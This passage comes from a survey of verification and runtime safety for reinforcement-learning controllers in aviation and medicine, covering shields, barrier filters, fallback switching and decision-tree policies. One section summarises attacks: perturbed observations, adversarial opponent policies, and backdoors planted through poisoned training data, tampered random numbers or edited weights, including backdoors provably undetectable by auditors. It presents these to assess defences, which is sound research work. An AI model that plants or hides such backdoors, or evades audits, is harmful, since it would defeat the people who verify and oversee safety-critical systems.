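Mandal and colleagues studied a spacecraft docking with another. Its state consists of two position and two velocity variables, and its speed limit tightens as it approaches, from about 0.22 metres per second at 10 metres to 0.2 at the dock. Ordinary reinforcement learning did not reliably produce safe policies. In 4,000 simulated runs, a network with two layers of 32 units always docked but kept to the speed limit in only 5 per cent of runs. A network with two layers of 64 units always docked and kept to the limit, while one with layers of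 200 units kept to it in 92 per cent of runs.

With a plain certificate, the training loop succeeded only once within its 12-hour limit, and only for the smallest starting region. Mandal and colleagues then fixed the certificate's values at the goal and in the unsafe region in advance, so that the network did not have to learn them. This worked for starting positions up to 3 metres from the dock in each direction. To cover more distant starting positions, they chained several policies. One policy docks from nearby, and each of the others brings the spacecraft from further out into the region that an earlier certificate covers. A chain of five covered starting positions up to 11 metres away and took about 5.7 hours to train and verify.

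*Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers* (2024), a companion paper, describes the problem and the policies as more complex than any in earlier work on formally verified controllers, but each policy has only 40 hidden units and each certificate has only 60.

Work in 2026 has mostly improved the method rather than extended it to larger systems. Ledesma Martin and Pauli test their method on a pendulum and a path-following vehicle. After certifying a region, they verify successive rings around it, which enlarges the certified region without retraining.

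Describing two aircraft manoeuvring in three dimensions takes at least nine variables, three for their relative position and six for their velocities, which is more than the largest system in the table has. A model of an intensive-care patient can have dozens. Certificates are more promising for narrow tasks, such as spacing two arrivals or controlling one drug, provided there is a trustworthy model of how the gap or the patient responds.

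### Shields

A shield checks every action the policy proposes and replaces any that would break a requirement, so the policy can be wrong without the system breaking that requirement. Alshiekh and colleagues applied the idea to reinforcement learning in 2018, using a program to compute the shield from a requirement written in temporal logic.

Linear temporal logic extends ordinary logic with operators about time, mainly "next", "eventually", "always" and "until" (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026, *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*). "Always not collide" is a complete requirement. Signal temporal logic, an extension, adds measured quantities and time limits, as in "whenever blood pressure falls below 65, it is back above 65 within ten minutes". It can also score how well a requirement was met. If aircraft must always stay at least 3 miles apart and the smallest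 gap during a flight was 3.4 miles, the score is 0.4.

To compute a shield, a program treats operation as a game against the environment and works out from which states the shield can always keep to the requirement. Take two arriving aircraft that must stay at least 3 miles apart. Each minute the gap shrinks by the closing rate, which is 0, 1 or 2 miles a minute, and the policy can then change the closing rate by at most 1. The program removes states until only the safe ones remain:

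1. It removes every state with a gap below 3 miles.
2. It removes the states that lead there whatever the policy does. These are a gap of 3 miles at a closing rate of 1, and gaps of 3 or 4 miles at a rate of 2.
3. It removes a gap of 5 miles at a rate of 2. The gap will shrink to 3 and the rate can drop only to 1, and the program has already removed that state.

The program doesn't need to remove any other states. The aircraft are safe at 3 miles or more with a closing rate of 0, at 4 or more with a rate of 1, and at 6 or more with a rate of 2. If wind can affect the outcome, the program also removes any state where every action might lead to a removed state.

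Now suppose the gap is 6 miles, the closing rate is 1, and the policy proposes raising the rate to 2. A minute later the gap would be 5 miles, which the requirement permits, but the aircraft could no longer avoid coming too close, so the shield keeps the rate at 1.

The drawback is that the shield has to run at every step. Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024) measured this overhead in *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained more than 250 policies for each of two navigation tasks and picked the best five for each. On the simpler task, Particle World, none of the five collided in 100 trials, yet a verifier found inputs on which each would act unsafely. This is not surprising, since 100 trials without a collision are only enough to suggest a failure rate below about 3 per cent.

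In longer use, these five policies had collision rates of 0.21 to 0.62 per cent. A full shield reduced the rate to zero. It changed 5 to 11 per cent of the actions but checked all of them, so the policies took 31 to 40 times as long to run.

Corsi and colleagues then used verification to find where the shield is unnecessary. A fast sampling method divides the inputs into regions that seem safe and regions that contain violations. A complete verifier checks the regions that seem safe and reclassifies any where it finds a counterexample. This can leave about 60,000 small unsafe regions, so a further step merges them into fewer, larger ones. The merged regions may include some safe inputs, which adds time but does no harm. During operation, the shield runs only inside the merged regions.

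| Task | Share of steps with the shield active | Slowdown with full shield | Slowdown with guided shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Particle World | 29 to 45% | 31 to 40 times | 13 to 22 times |
| Mapless Navigation | 1 to 62% | 4.4 to 4.8 times | 1.5 to 3.6 times |

The guarantees are weaker for Mapless Navigation, in which a robot finds its way through an unknown space. To save time, Corsi and colleagues skipped the complete verifier for this task, so its results come from the sampling method alone and are only probabilistic.

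A slowdown of this size matters for a robot that makes many decisions per second on a small processor, but much less in air traffic control or medicine. If an air traffic policy needs a millisecond to choose an advisory, a full shield would raise that to about 40 milliseconds, well within the second before the next decision. For a treatment policy that acts every few hours, the delay is negligible.

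### Barrier functions as filters

A barrier function can also work as a filter during operation. The filter searches for the action closest to the policy's proposal that keeps the next state on the safe side of the barrier. Suppose the drone is 0.9 metres off its track, must stay within 1 metre, and can be pushed up to 0.06 metres in a second by wind. Without a correction, it would be 1.08 metres off a second later, and wind could increase that to 1.14, so the correction must be −0.14 or stronger. The filter would replace a proposed correction of +0.1 with −0.14 but leave a proposal of −0.45 unchanged.

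Because the filter checks the action, nobody has to verify the network. When states and actions are continuous, the filter's calculation is also easier than computing a shield. Marzari and colleagues note that researchers have so far demonstrated shields mainly on small problems with discrete states.

### Handing over to a simpler controller

In the Simplex design, an unverified controller operates the system until a monitor predicts trouble, and a simple verified controller then takes over. The monitor has to switch while the backup can still recover. Suppose the drone can correct by at most 0.3 metres a second and there is no wind. The backup can bring it back from any distance below 1.5 metres, but at 1.5 metres it can only hold the drone there, since 1.2 × 1.5 − 0.3 = 1.5. From 1 metre off, a single bad action by the learned policy could take the drone to 1.2 × 1 + 0.3 = 1.5 metres, so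 the backup has to take over before the drone is 1 metre off.

This calculation is easy for one number but difficult for a real aircraft in wind. In *Runtime Safety Assurance Using Reinforcement Learning*, Lazarus, Lopez and Kochenderfer (2020) instead used reinforcement learning to train the switch for a six-rotor drone that must stay inside a permitted area. Their backup cuts the thrust and opens a parachute, so the switch works only once per flight. They gave the switch a simple linear formula based on the drone's velocity, the nearest edge of the area and the wind, so that people could understand and verify it. In their experiments, it consistently outperformed a switch that engineers designed by hand.

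The reward function deducts 1 for leaving the permitted area and α for opening the parachute. If α is 0.1, a switch that maximises reward lets the drone keep flying whenever the chance of leaving the area is below roughly 10 per cent. Lowering α makes the switch more cautious but ends more flights by parachute. Such a switch needs its own proof before anyone can call the whole system verified.

The backup can also be a person. In 2023, the US Air Force and the defence research agency DARPA flew the X-62A, a modified F-16 fighter, under the control of learned policies in practice dogfights against another F-16. Safety pilots on board could disconnect the policy, so the tests could go ahead without a proof that the policy was safe. This approach relies on the pilot recognising a dangerous action in time, which cannot be proved either.

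Malaniya, Bolychev and Osinenko (2026), in *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees*, use switching to guarantee that a system reaches its goal. They assume that a fallback policy already does so reliably, if inefficiently, and combine it with a learned policy that performs better but has no guarantee. The choice between them depends on the learned policy's critic, a network that estimates the future reward from the present state. The wrapper stores a record value and applies these rules:

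- If the critic's estimate beats the record by at least a fixed amount ν, the learned policy acts and the estimate becomes the new record.
- Otherwise the fallback policy acts, except that the learned policy still gets its turn with a probability that shrinks over time.
- Once the system is at the goal, the fallback policy normally takes over.

The proof first bounds the number of records the estimate can set. For example, if the estimate starts at −500, can never exceed 0, and must improve by at least 10 to set a record, it can set at most 50 records. The probabilities of the random exceptions shrink fast enough that only finitely many occur. After some point, therefore, only the fallback policy acts, and by assumption it reaches the goal from whatever state the system is in.

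The proof holds even if the critic is inaccurate, provided its estimates have an upper limit, and the wrapper needs no model of the environment. However, the guarantee comes entirely from the fallback policy, and proving that the fallback works usually requires a model. Malaniya and colleagues report that the wrapper performed well in four simulated tasks and achieved the highest possible observed rate of reaching the goal. They also state that it does not prevent violations of safety limits along the way.

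### Objections to enforcing safety during operation

Most shields and filters need a model of what each action will do, a requirement that Corsi and colleagues list as a limitation of their method. Like closed-loop proofs, they can fail when that model is wrong. A shield may also use the same sensors as the policy. If the radar misplaces an intruder by a mile, the policy may choose a dangerous turn and the shield may approve it because of the same error, so a backup is more useful if it has independent sensors.

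A shield also needs at least one safe action in every state it allows. Suppose the drone can correct its position by at most 0.2 metres a second, and wind can push it by up to 0.06 metres a second. At 0.7 metres off its track, the strongest correction just holds it in place against the strongest wind, since 1.2 × 0.7 − 0.2 + 0.06 = 0.7. Beyond that distance, steady wind at that strength will eventually carry it past the 1-metre limit whatever the filter does. Engineers must therefore keep the drone within 0.7 metres of its track, although the requirement permits 1 metre.

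A car can often stop when no other action is safe, but an airliner can't stop in mid-air. In medicine, doing nothing may be as dangerous as acting. For example, if a patient has low blood pressure and fluid in the lungs, giving more fluid may harm the lungs and withholding it may leave the pressure too low. For cases where every action breaks a rule, the designers have to decide in advance which rule the shield may break, or have the system call a doctor.

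Another objection is that shields block useful actions. Corsi and colleagues acknowledge that a shield's substitute action is safe but not necessarily the best safe action. With a cautious model, the shield blocks more useful actions because it rejects any that might be dangerous under worst-case assumptions. The policy may also keep proposing the same blocked action, so that an aircraft, for example, circles safely but never lands. Designers can reduce this problem by training the policy with the shield in place and by proving separately that the policy and shield together still reach the goal.

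Marzari and colleagues make the broadest objection, that certificates and shields shift the burden of verification without removing it. Someone must still prove that the shield, its model and its software are correct. This is usually worthwhile, because a shield that enforces a minimum distance is much simpler than a policy that manages traffic, and engineers can trace its rules to written requirements. A full shield also stays valid when developers retrain the policy, but a verification-guided shield does not, because retraining changes the regions where the policy is safe. In Particle World, verifying those regions took between 1.4 and 2.3 hours for each policy, and developers would have to repeat it for every new version.

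## How can a policy be attacked, and which defences are proven?

A faulty radar can mislead both a policy and its shield, and an attacker can cause the same fault deliberately at the worst possible moment. How much harm an attack can do depends on what the attacker controls and knows, which a threat model specifies. Some attackers falsify the policy's observations, such as position reports or laboratory values. Others control another agent, such as the intruder aircraft. An attacker who gets into the developer's computers can tamper with the training data, the reward or the finished weights.

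### Falsified observations

Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, used three RL algorithms to train policies on four Atari video games, then attacked the policies by altering the images they received during play. Many policies lost half their score or more even when the attack could change each pixel's brightness by at most 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is about a quarter of the gap between neighbouring brightness levels in an ordinary 8-bit image, so nobody looking at the screen would notice the change.

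Such small changes matter because their effects add up across the inputs. Suppose an action's score is a weighted sum of the inputs, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …. An attacker who shifts every input by ε in the harmful direction lowers the score by ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + …). The Atari policies take in four images of 84 by 84 pixels, or 28,224 numbers. If the weights have an average absolute value of 0.1, a shift of 0.001 in every pixel lowers the score by 2.8. With the same average weight and the five inputs of an ACAS Xu network, that shift would lower the score by only 0.0005. Huang and colleagues note that neural networks, though not linear, are often close to linear over surprisingly large regions.

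A policy with few inputs is therefore less exposed to this kind of attack, but no less exposed to larger changes in one or two inputs. Huang and colleagues' attack did the most damage when it concentrated the total allowed change on a few pixels. In the table-tennis game *Pong*, the most harmful change was drawing a fake ball below the real one, which is much like reporting an aircraft where there is none.

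Keeping the network secret gives limited protection. Huang and colleagues computed input changes that would harm one policy and applied them to another trained on the same game. The attack was weaker, but in most games it still lowered the score significantly, even when the two policies were trained with different algorithms. An attacker with a similar simulator could therefore train their own policy and use it to develop the attack.

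Rounding the altered image to 8 bits undoes the invisible attacks, so the attacker would have to change the data somewhere between the camera and the network. False position reports and altered patient records don't have this weakness, because the attacker can make those changes as large as the system will accept.

### Hostile opponents

An attacker usually can't edit the data inside another aircraft, but can fly in front of it. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) tested whether an opponent's behaviour alone can make a policy fail. The victim policies controlled simulated humanoid robots and had trained against copies of their opponents for at least 680 million time steps. The researchers trained a new opponent for 20 million steps, less than 3 per cent as many. They could observe the victim's actions but not its weights.

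In one game, the victim is a runner that wins by getting past a blocker. A normal blocker stopped the runner in 47 per cent of games, and the adversarial blocker stopped it in 86 per cent. The adversarial blocker lay on the ground in contorted positions, and the runner fell over without being touched. Unusual behaviour alone does not explain this, because blockers that moved at random or not at all won less than 1 per cent of games.

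Gleave and colleagues then fixed the victim's observation of its opponent at a typical starting position, so that the victim could no longer see what the blocker was doing. The victim then lost 78 per cent of games against the normal blocker, up from 47 per cent, but won 99 per cent against the hostile one, so the hostile blocker had been winning through what the victim saw rather than by getting in its way.

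Retraining the runner against this blocker cut the blocker's win rate from 87 to about 10 per cent. But when Gleave and colleagues repeated the attack on the retrained runner, they found a new blocker that won at least as often as the first, this time by tripping the runner.

These victims may have been weak players, so Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go. Their first attack tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind. It won 99.9 per cent of games when KataGo played without look-ahead search, and training it took 0.13 per cent of the computation used to train KataGo.

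After they blocked that trick with a fixed rule, they trained a second attack, which leads KataGo to lose a large ring-shaped group of stones. This attack won more than 97 per cent of games against KataGo at a superhuman level of search, and 72 per cent when KataGo examined ten million positions per move. The attacking program loses to amateurs, but a human expert can learn its method and use it to beat KataGo.

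KataGo's developer responded by adding positions from the attack to its training. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence and two others. One alternated attack and defence for nine rounds, and the other replaced KataGo's network with a transformer. They then trained new attacks against each defended program.

| Defence | Positions examined per move | Games won by a new attack |
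|---|---|---|
| Training on known attacks, 2023 version | 512 | 91% |
| Training on known attacks, 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer network | 65,536 | 78% |

The two attacks in the table that beat the program with nine rounds of defence used less than 5 per cent and 26 per cent of its training computation. The defences helped, since the attack that used less computation won only 4 per cent of games once the program examined 4,096 positions per move. The defended programs also did well against the attacks they had trained on. They would therefore have passed a safety test that replays known attacks, even though a new attacker could still beat them. Most of the new attacks used another ring-shaped group, which a human player who had seen the first would recognise.

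Tseng and colleagues point out that Go should be one of the easier games to defend, because an attacker can only place a stone or pass. An intruder aircraft has more freedom, but a collision avoidance policy observes only a few numbers about it. This may make the policy harder to attack, since Gleave and colleagues found a similar attack much less effective between simpler robots, where the victim has fewer of the attacker's joints to observe. Developers of safety-critical systems also usually freeze a policy after approving it, which prevents new faults but lets an attacker practise against a policy that doesn't change.

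The proven defence against a hostile opponent is a closed-loop proof that covers every manoeuvre the intruder could make within stated limits, as the proof by Cleaveland and colleagues does. Within those limits, a network proven to follow their safe strategy would be safe from a hostile pilot as well as a careless one.

### Backdoors planted during training

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the policy observes a chosen trigger. In *TrojDRL*, Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues (2019) planted backdoors in policies for six Atari games. The trigger was a patch of 3 by 3 pixels in the corner of the image. They considered a dishonest contractor who runs the whole training process, and a weaker attacker who controls only the simulator and so can alter observations and rewards but not the policy's actions.

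For attacks that aimed at one particular action, tampering with 20,000 of 80 million training states (0.025 per cent) was enough to make the policies take that action at least 99 per cent of the time when the patch appeared. In the game *Breakout*, policies with a backdoor lost a life after an average of 20 to 26 consecutive images with the patch, while a clean policy lasted 723. Without the patch, the backdoored policies lasted 621 to 741 images and the clean policy 613, so ordinary testing would not have revealed the backdoor. The weaker attacker did almost as much damage as the contractor.

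Rathbun, Amato and Oprea (2024) proved in *SleeperNets* that an attacker can alter the training task so that its best policy always takes the attacker's chosen action when the trigger appears, and is also the best policy for the original task. Fully successful training therefore produces a policy that has a working backdoor and still gets the best possible score on the original task. The proof assumes that the trigger never occurs naturally and that the attacker can calculate the value of each state exactly.

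In practice the attacker has to estimate those values. Rathbun and colleagues did this in six simulated tasks, including driving and trading, and altered recorded observations and rewards after each training run. The trigger worked every time in all six tasks, and the policies earned at least 96.5 per cent of a clean policy's reward. On a motorway-merging task, a version of the TrojDRL attack limited to the same kind of tampering worked only 57 per cent of the time. The new attack sometimes needs unusually large changes to rewards, which a developer checking for outliers might notice.

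Both experiments trained policies in simulators, so they don't show how easily someone could poison hospital records. In a set of 100,000 records, 0.025 per cent is 25 records.

Later work has made backdoors look more practical. *Plan2Cleanse* (2026) describes earlier attacks triggered by a sequence of an opponent's moves, so an attacker could in principle activate a backdoor by flying a particular pattern. The paper also proposes a defence that uses planning while the policy operates. *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (2026) reports successful attacks on a physical wheeled robot, a TurtleBot3, with printable triggers. According to *Beyond Training-time Poisoning* (2025), many earlier attacks require unrealistic access to the developer's systems, but an attacker can also plant a backdoor by editing the weights of a finished policy. Developers therefore need to secure the training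 computers and also check that the installed weights are the approved ones, for example with a cryptographic fingerprint of the file.

Tools for finding backdoors in image classifiers did poorly on policies. Kiourti and colleagues tried one that looks for unusual clusters in the network's internal values, and it failed because so few training states carried the trigger. Another tool, Neural Cleanse, reconstructed a trigger close to the real one when the backdoor always caused the same action, but not when it caused random actions, which would be just as dangerous in an aircraft.

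### Certificates for single actions

Defences that rely on retraining or detection may fail against a new attack. Certified robustness is a proof that no attack within a stated limit can succeed, including attacks not yet invented.

Zhang and colleagues (2020) model attacks on a policy's observations as a state-adversarial MDP. The environment is in state s, but the attacker shows the policy another state from a permitted set around s, such as all states within 50 feet. The policy acts on the state it is shown, while the reward and the next state depend on s. A solver that checks local robustness can prove that the policy chooses the same action for every state in the set, in which case the attack has no effect at that step.

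If every action in a run has such a certificate, the attack changes none of them, so the reward stays the same. But Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a single uncertified action can make the guarantee on the total reward useless. If each action independently has a 99 per cent chance of being certifiable, all the actions are certifiable in only about 37 per cent (0.99¹⁰⁰) of runs with 100 actions.

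When a verifier can't certify an action, it can continue by following every action that the attacker could cause. CROP (Wu et al., 2021) uses this kind of search to find a lower bound on the total reward, and it also certifies single actions. The search can grow quickly. For example, ten uncertified decisions, each with two possible actions, give 1,024 possible runs.

### Certificates for a whole run

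Kumar and colleagues avoid this search by certifying the total reward directly. Their method, policy smoothing, adds random noise to every observation before the policy receives it. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The attacker may add a disturbance εₜ at each step t, and may choose it after watching everything that has happened so far. The only limit is on the total:

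√(‖ε₁‖² + ‖ε₂‖² + …) ≤ B,

where ‖εₜ‖ is the size of the disturbance at step t. If the smoothed policy succeeds with probability at least p when nobody attacks it, then under any such attack it succeeds with probability at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z.

Suppose a smoothed policy keeps two aircraft apart in 99 per cent of encounters. Since Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.326, if B equals σ the policy still succeeds with probability at least Φ(2.326 − 1) = Φ(1.326), or about 91 per cent. The guarantee falls to 63 per cent if B is 2σ and to 25 per cent if B is 3σ.

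The formula comes from the worst possible case, in which the policy's failure depends only on the noise in one number at the first step. Suppose the policy fails whenever that noise exceeds 2.326σ, which happens 1 per cent of the time. An attacker who uses the whole budget to add σ to that number raises the failure rate to about 9 per cent, because the policy now fails whenever the noise exceeds 1.326σ. Kumar and colleagues proved that no attack within the budget, even an adaptive one, can do more harm than this. Because such a case can exist, nobody can improve the bound without assuming more about the task.

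The proof holds for networks of any size or type, but p has to be estimated by sampling. Kumar and colleagues ran 10,000 trials of each policy on four simple tasks and used a 95 per cent confidence bound. In a one-point version of *Pong* and a pole-balancing task, the smoothed policies' guaranteed scores under any permitted attack were higher than ordinary policies' scores under an actual attack.

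Sampling also limits how strong the guarantee can be. If all 10,000 trials succeed, the 3/n rule puts p at 0.9997 or higher. With B equal to σ, the formula then guarantees a success rate of about 99.2 per cent. That allows one failure in about 130 encounters, whereas aviation engineers aim for one in a billion.

A longer task weakens the guarantee because B limits the disturbance over the whole run. Suppose σ is 100 feet and the attacker falsifies only the distance to the intruder. With B = σ, the attacker can change one reading by 100 feet, or each of 100 readings by 10 feet. Changing 100 readings by 50 feet each would require B = 500 feet, or 5σ, and the guaranteed success rate would fall below 1 per cent. Kumar and colleagues report that their certificates did not scale to a full game of *Pong*.

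More noise would allow a larger budget, but it also makes the task harder for the policy, which lowers p. To improve this trade-off, *CAMP in the Odyssey* (2025) trains policies to maximise the size of the disturbance the certificate covers. *Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* (2023) extends the method to attackers who alter the policy's actions as well as its observations.

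None of these certificates covers disturbances larger than the stated limit, such as a position report that is miles off or a patient record containing another patient's blood results. Like closed-loop proofs, they also depend on the environment behaving as it did in the model or the trials.

A certificate describes the finished policy, so it holds even if an attacker compromised its training. No trigger within the certificate's budget can push the success rate below the bound. But an attacker can choose a larger trigger, which the certificate does not cover and ordinary trials will not include.

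### Backdoors that no practical test can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), by Goldwasser and colleagues, proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, an auditor cannot always detect a backdoor, even with careful inspection.

The first result concerns an auditor who can only query the model. The backdoor uses a digital signature scheme, in which anyone can check a signature but only the holder of a secret key can produce one. The backdoored model gives the attacker's chosen answer when its input contains a valid signature, and otherwise behaves like the original model. An auditor who found an input on which the two models differ would have forged a signature, so if forging signatures is infeasible, finding the backdoor is too. This construction works for any model.

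The second result covers an auditor who has the weights, the training data and the random numbers used in training. The attacker tampers with the random numbers but leaves them looking random. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm can then tell the backdoored model from one without a backdoor. This proof is narrower, because it covers only certain simple models with random weights in their first layer. It also assumes that certain mathematical problems, one of them closely related to modern encryption, are infeasible to solve.

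Both results are about classifiers, not policies trained by reinforcement learning. But a policy that picks one of five advisories is a classifier at each step, so the first result should carry over if the inputs have room to hide a signature. In that case, an audit that relies on queries cannot certify that a policy has no backdoor, however many queries it makes. Access to the weights helps detect many backdoors, but the second result shows that some can escape detection even then.

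Even a complete verifier might take impractically long on a network that contains a signature check, but a completed proof also covers backdoors. If a verifier proves that a network never advises "clear of conflict" for inputs in a certain region, no trigger in that region can make it do so. An auditor can therefore rule out particular harmful actions without knowing whether a backdoor exists, and a shield can do the same during operation.

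Rounding the inputs, as Bak and Tran do, should also help protect a policy that has few inputs, because it removes the low-order digits where an attacker could hide a signature.

### Controlling the training and repairing the model

Auditors can also examine how developers produced a policy. Rathbun and colleagues recommend training on isolated computers and looking for attacks during training. To guard against tampered random numbers, the auditor would have to supply the numbers or take them from a public source, and then check that the developer used them. It isn't enough for the developer to reveal the numbers afterwards.

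Some backdoors are also easier to find than the theorem might suggest. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers attackers who act only through the labels of poisoned training data. The training procedure then has to learn from labelled examples which inputs contain the trigger. A defender with as many labelled examples can run the same procedure and learn the same rule, so these attackers cannot install a rule that is too hard for such a defender to learn.

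Kaneko confirmed this pattern in four language models, but the result does not apply to attackers who tamper with the weights or the random numbers, as in the attacks by Goldwasser and colleagues. It also assumes that the defender already has examples of the trigger, which may be available only after an attack. It is unclear whether the result covers an attacker like the one in *SleeperNets*, who adjusts rewards throughout training.

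Cryptographers have also proposed repairing a model without finding the backdoor. Suppose the correct output f(x) is known to be a weighted sum of the inputs, so that f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r) for any r. The user picks a random r, runs the model on x + r and on r, and subtracts the second output from the first. Even if x contains a trigger, x + r and r each look random and almost certainly do not contain one. The user repeats this with several values of r and takes the median, so that an occasional wrong answer does no harm.

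The repair works only because the correct rule has a simple structure that is known in advance. The right advisory in an encounter is not a weighted sum of distances and speeds, and the right treatment for sepsis is not a weighted sum of patient measurements. The method therefore gives no guarantee for policies in these safety-critical settings, which most need one.

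## Does an interpretable policy make verification easier?

Engineers can choose a policy with a simpler form instead of defending and verifying a neural network. An interpretable policy, such as a small decision tree, has a rule for choosing actions that a person can read directly. A post-hoc explanation leaves the black-box policy in place and adds a separate account of its decisions, such as a saliency map, which highlights the parts of an image that seem to have influenced an action most. Because this account is separate from the policy, it may misdescribe how the network chooses actions.

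A policy that people can read can still be hard for a computer to verify. The rule "if a number is even, halve it; if it is odd, triple it and add one" is easy to follow, yet nobody has proved that repeating it from any positive whole number eventually leads to 1. A decision tree with thousands of leaves, on the other hand, is too large for a person to read, but a computer can quickly check every leaf.

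### How VIPER turns a network into a tree

A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions, each comparing one input with a threshold, until it reaches a leaf that gives the action. Trees are hard to train by reinforcement learning because their questions can't be adjusted in small steps the way a network's weights can. In *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) tried an earlier method that trains a tree directly. On cart-pole, the task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, that method reached only about half the maximum reward after 200,000 runs.

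Their own method, VIPER, first trains a neural network and then fits a tree that imitates it:

1. Run the network in a simulator and record the states it visits and the action it takes in each.
2. Give each state a weight that reflects how costly a mistake there would be.
3. Draw a training set in proportion to the weights and fit a tree to it with a standard algorithm.
4. Run the tree, record the states it visits, and label each with the action the network would have taken.
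5. Add these states to the data and repeat from step 2. At the end, keep the best tree.

Step 4 matters because a tree that copies the network imperfectly soon reaches states that the network never visits. The weight in step 2 is

w(s) = V(s) − min Q(s, a),

where V(s) is the future reward the network expects from state s, and the minimum is the reward it expects after the worst possible action. Suppose V is 10 in two states. In one, the intruder is far away and the worst advisory still leads to a reward of 9, so the weight is 1. In the other, the intruder is close and the worst advisory leads to −990, so the weight is 1,000. The second state will appear about a thousand times as often in the training set.

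Counting mistakes without weighing their effects can favour the wrong policy. Bastani and colleagues construct a task in which one policy differs from the best policy in only one state on its route, but that state is critical, so the policy receives no reward. Another policy differs from the best one almost everywhere but receives nearly the full reward.

Weighting also makes the trees smaller. On the Atari game *Pong*, VIPER's tree needed 769 nodes (questions and leaves) for a perfect score, while the same procedure without weights needed 7,967. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that VIPER's trees do not achieve the best possible trade-off between size and performance. *MAVIPER* (2022) extends the method to several policies acting at once.

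### Why trees are easy to check

A tree of depth 3 has at most three tests on the path to any leaf, so it has at most 2³ = 8 leaves. Each leaf covers a box, meaning a range for each input, and gives one action throughout that box. To check a single-decision property, a verifier only has to compare these boxes with the inputs the property covers.

Suppose a collision avoidance tree first checks whether the intruder is more than 20,000 feet away. If it is, the advisory is "clear of conflict". Otherwise, the tree advises a right turn if the intruder is on the left and a left turn if it is not. To prove that the tree never advises "clear of conflict" when the intruder is within 8,000 feet, the verifier examines the only leaf with that advisory. That leaf covers only distances above 20,000 feet, so the property holds.

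Robustness is just as easy to calculate. If the intruder is 19,400 feet away and 20 degrees to the left, the advisory stays the same as long as the distance error is below 600 feet and the angle error is below 20 degrees.

The work of verifying a decision tree grows in proportion to its number of leaves, whereas the number of on-off patterns in a ReLU network can double with every unit. However, a policy is not easy to verify just because it is a tree. Çağlar Aytekin showed in 2022 that any ReLU network can be rewritten as a decision tree whose questions compare weighted sums of the inputs. Such a tree may need a leaf for every on-off pattern that occurs, so rewriting a large network this way would not make it easier to verify.

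### What Bastani and colleagues proved

The table shows the trees that Bastani and colleagues extracted. Half-cheetah is a simulated running robot, and toy *Pong* is a simplified game in which one player keeps a ball from reaching the bottom of the screen.

| Task | Nodes | Reward lost | What they verified | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atari *Pong* | 769 | None | How large an error each of five states tolerates | Under 3 seconds per state |
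| Toy *Pong* | 31 | None | The paddle never misses the ball, after a repair | Under 5 seconds |
| Cart-pole, moving right | 3 | None | The pole stays up for 10 steps | 1.5 seconds |
| Cart-pole, staying in place | 3 | None | The system is stable near its target | 3.9 seconds |
| Half-cheetah | 9,757 | 4% | Nothing | – |

The toy *Pong* proof has no time limit because the solver showed that a ball starting in the upper half of the screen always returns there within 40 steps, so the argument repeats. The two cart-pole proofs rest on simplified equations of motion. For the stability proof, Bastani and colleagues also had to use a conventional controller as the teacher instead of the neural network, because neither the network nor the tree that imitated it was stable.

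For comparison, they used Reluplex to measure the robustness of a *Pong* network at the same five states. Reluplex took between 12 and 649 seconds on four of them and timed out after an hour on the fifth. These timings are now mainly of historical interest, since verifiers have become much faster. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, also object that such comparisons partly measure the difference between two pieces of software. A better argument for trees is how the computation needed for verification grows with the size of the policy.

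The toy *Pong* tree had only 31 nodes and played perfectly in 50 test games, but the solver found a fault. When the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle could swing back and forth and miss it. The tree's structure made this easy to fix. Bastani and colleagues identified a region where the tree chose a clearly bad action and added one check at the top that selects a safer action there. The solver then proved that the repaired tree never loses. The repair left the tree's actions outside that region unchanged, which is hard to ensure when changing a network's weights.

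### Longer runs are still difficult

Verifying many decisions in a row remains difficult even when the policy is a decision tree. At each step, the verifier splits the set of possible states along the tree's boundaries and computes where each piece moves under the action the tree assigns to it. The next step may split every piece again. Even a tree with two leaves could produce 2¹⁰ = 1,024 pieces in ten steps and about 10⁶⁰ in 200.

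König, Marton and colleagues (2026), in *VESPA*, reduce this number by dropping any piece that lies inside another piece with the same action. They tried to verify three cart-pole trees they had trained with VIPER and three tree policies from a newer method. All six earned nearly the maximum reward and were proved safe for 10 steps, the length that Bastani and colleagues had checked, but none could be proved safe for 200 steps.

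Some of these failed proof attempts may be false alarms, because the method uses over-approximations. But König and colleagues found real failures in two of the VIPER trees. One tree failed from only 12 of 100 million random starting states, so 1,000 test runs would have had about a 0.01 per cent chance of revealing the fault. The other had a depth of 3, so it had at most eight leaves. A person could read all its rules in a minute, but would still have to work out where they lead over 200 steps.

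VESPA also uses failed proofs to improve a policy. It traces each violation back several steps to states from which the policy might still recover, then continues training with half the runs starting there. The results differed between two tasks:

- **Cart-pole (four inputs).** The average number of steps proved safe rose from 64 to at least 93, but the average reward fell from 496 to 423. The verifier ran out of memory in 40 of 48 runs, and none reached a proof for all 200 steps.
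- **Mountain Car (two inputs).** A car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. In 53 of 60 runs, the method produced a policy that provably reaches the top within 200 steps from every permitted start. The average reward rose from 84 to 92.

Continued training without these starting states also succeeded on Mountain Car in 46 runs, so the counterexamples helped but were not essential. All of these proofs need exact equations of motion.

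### The cost in performance

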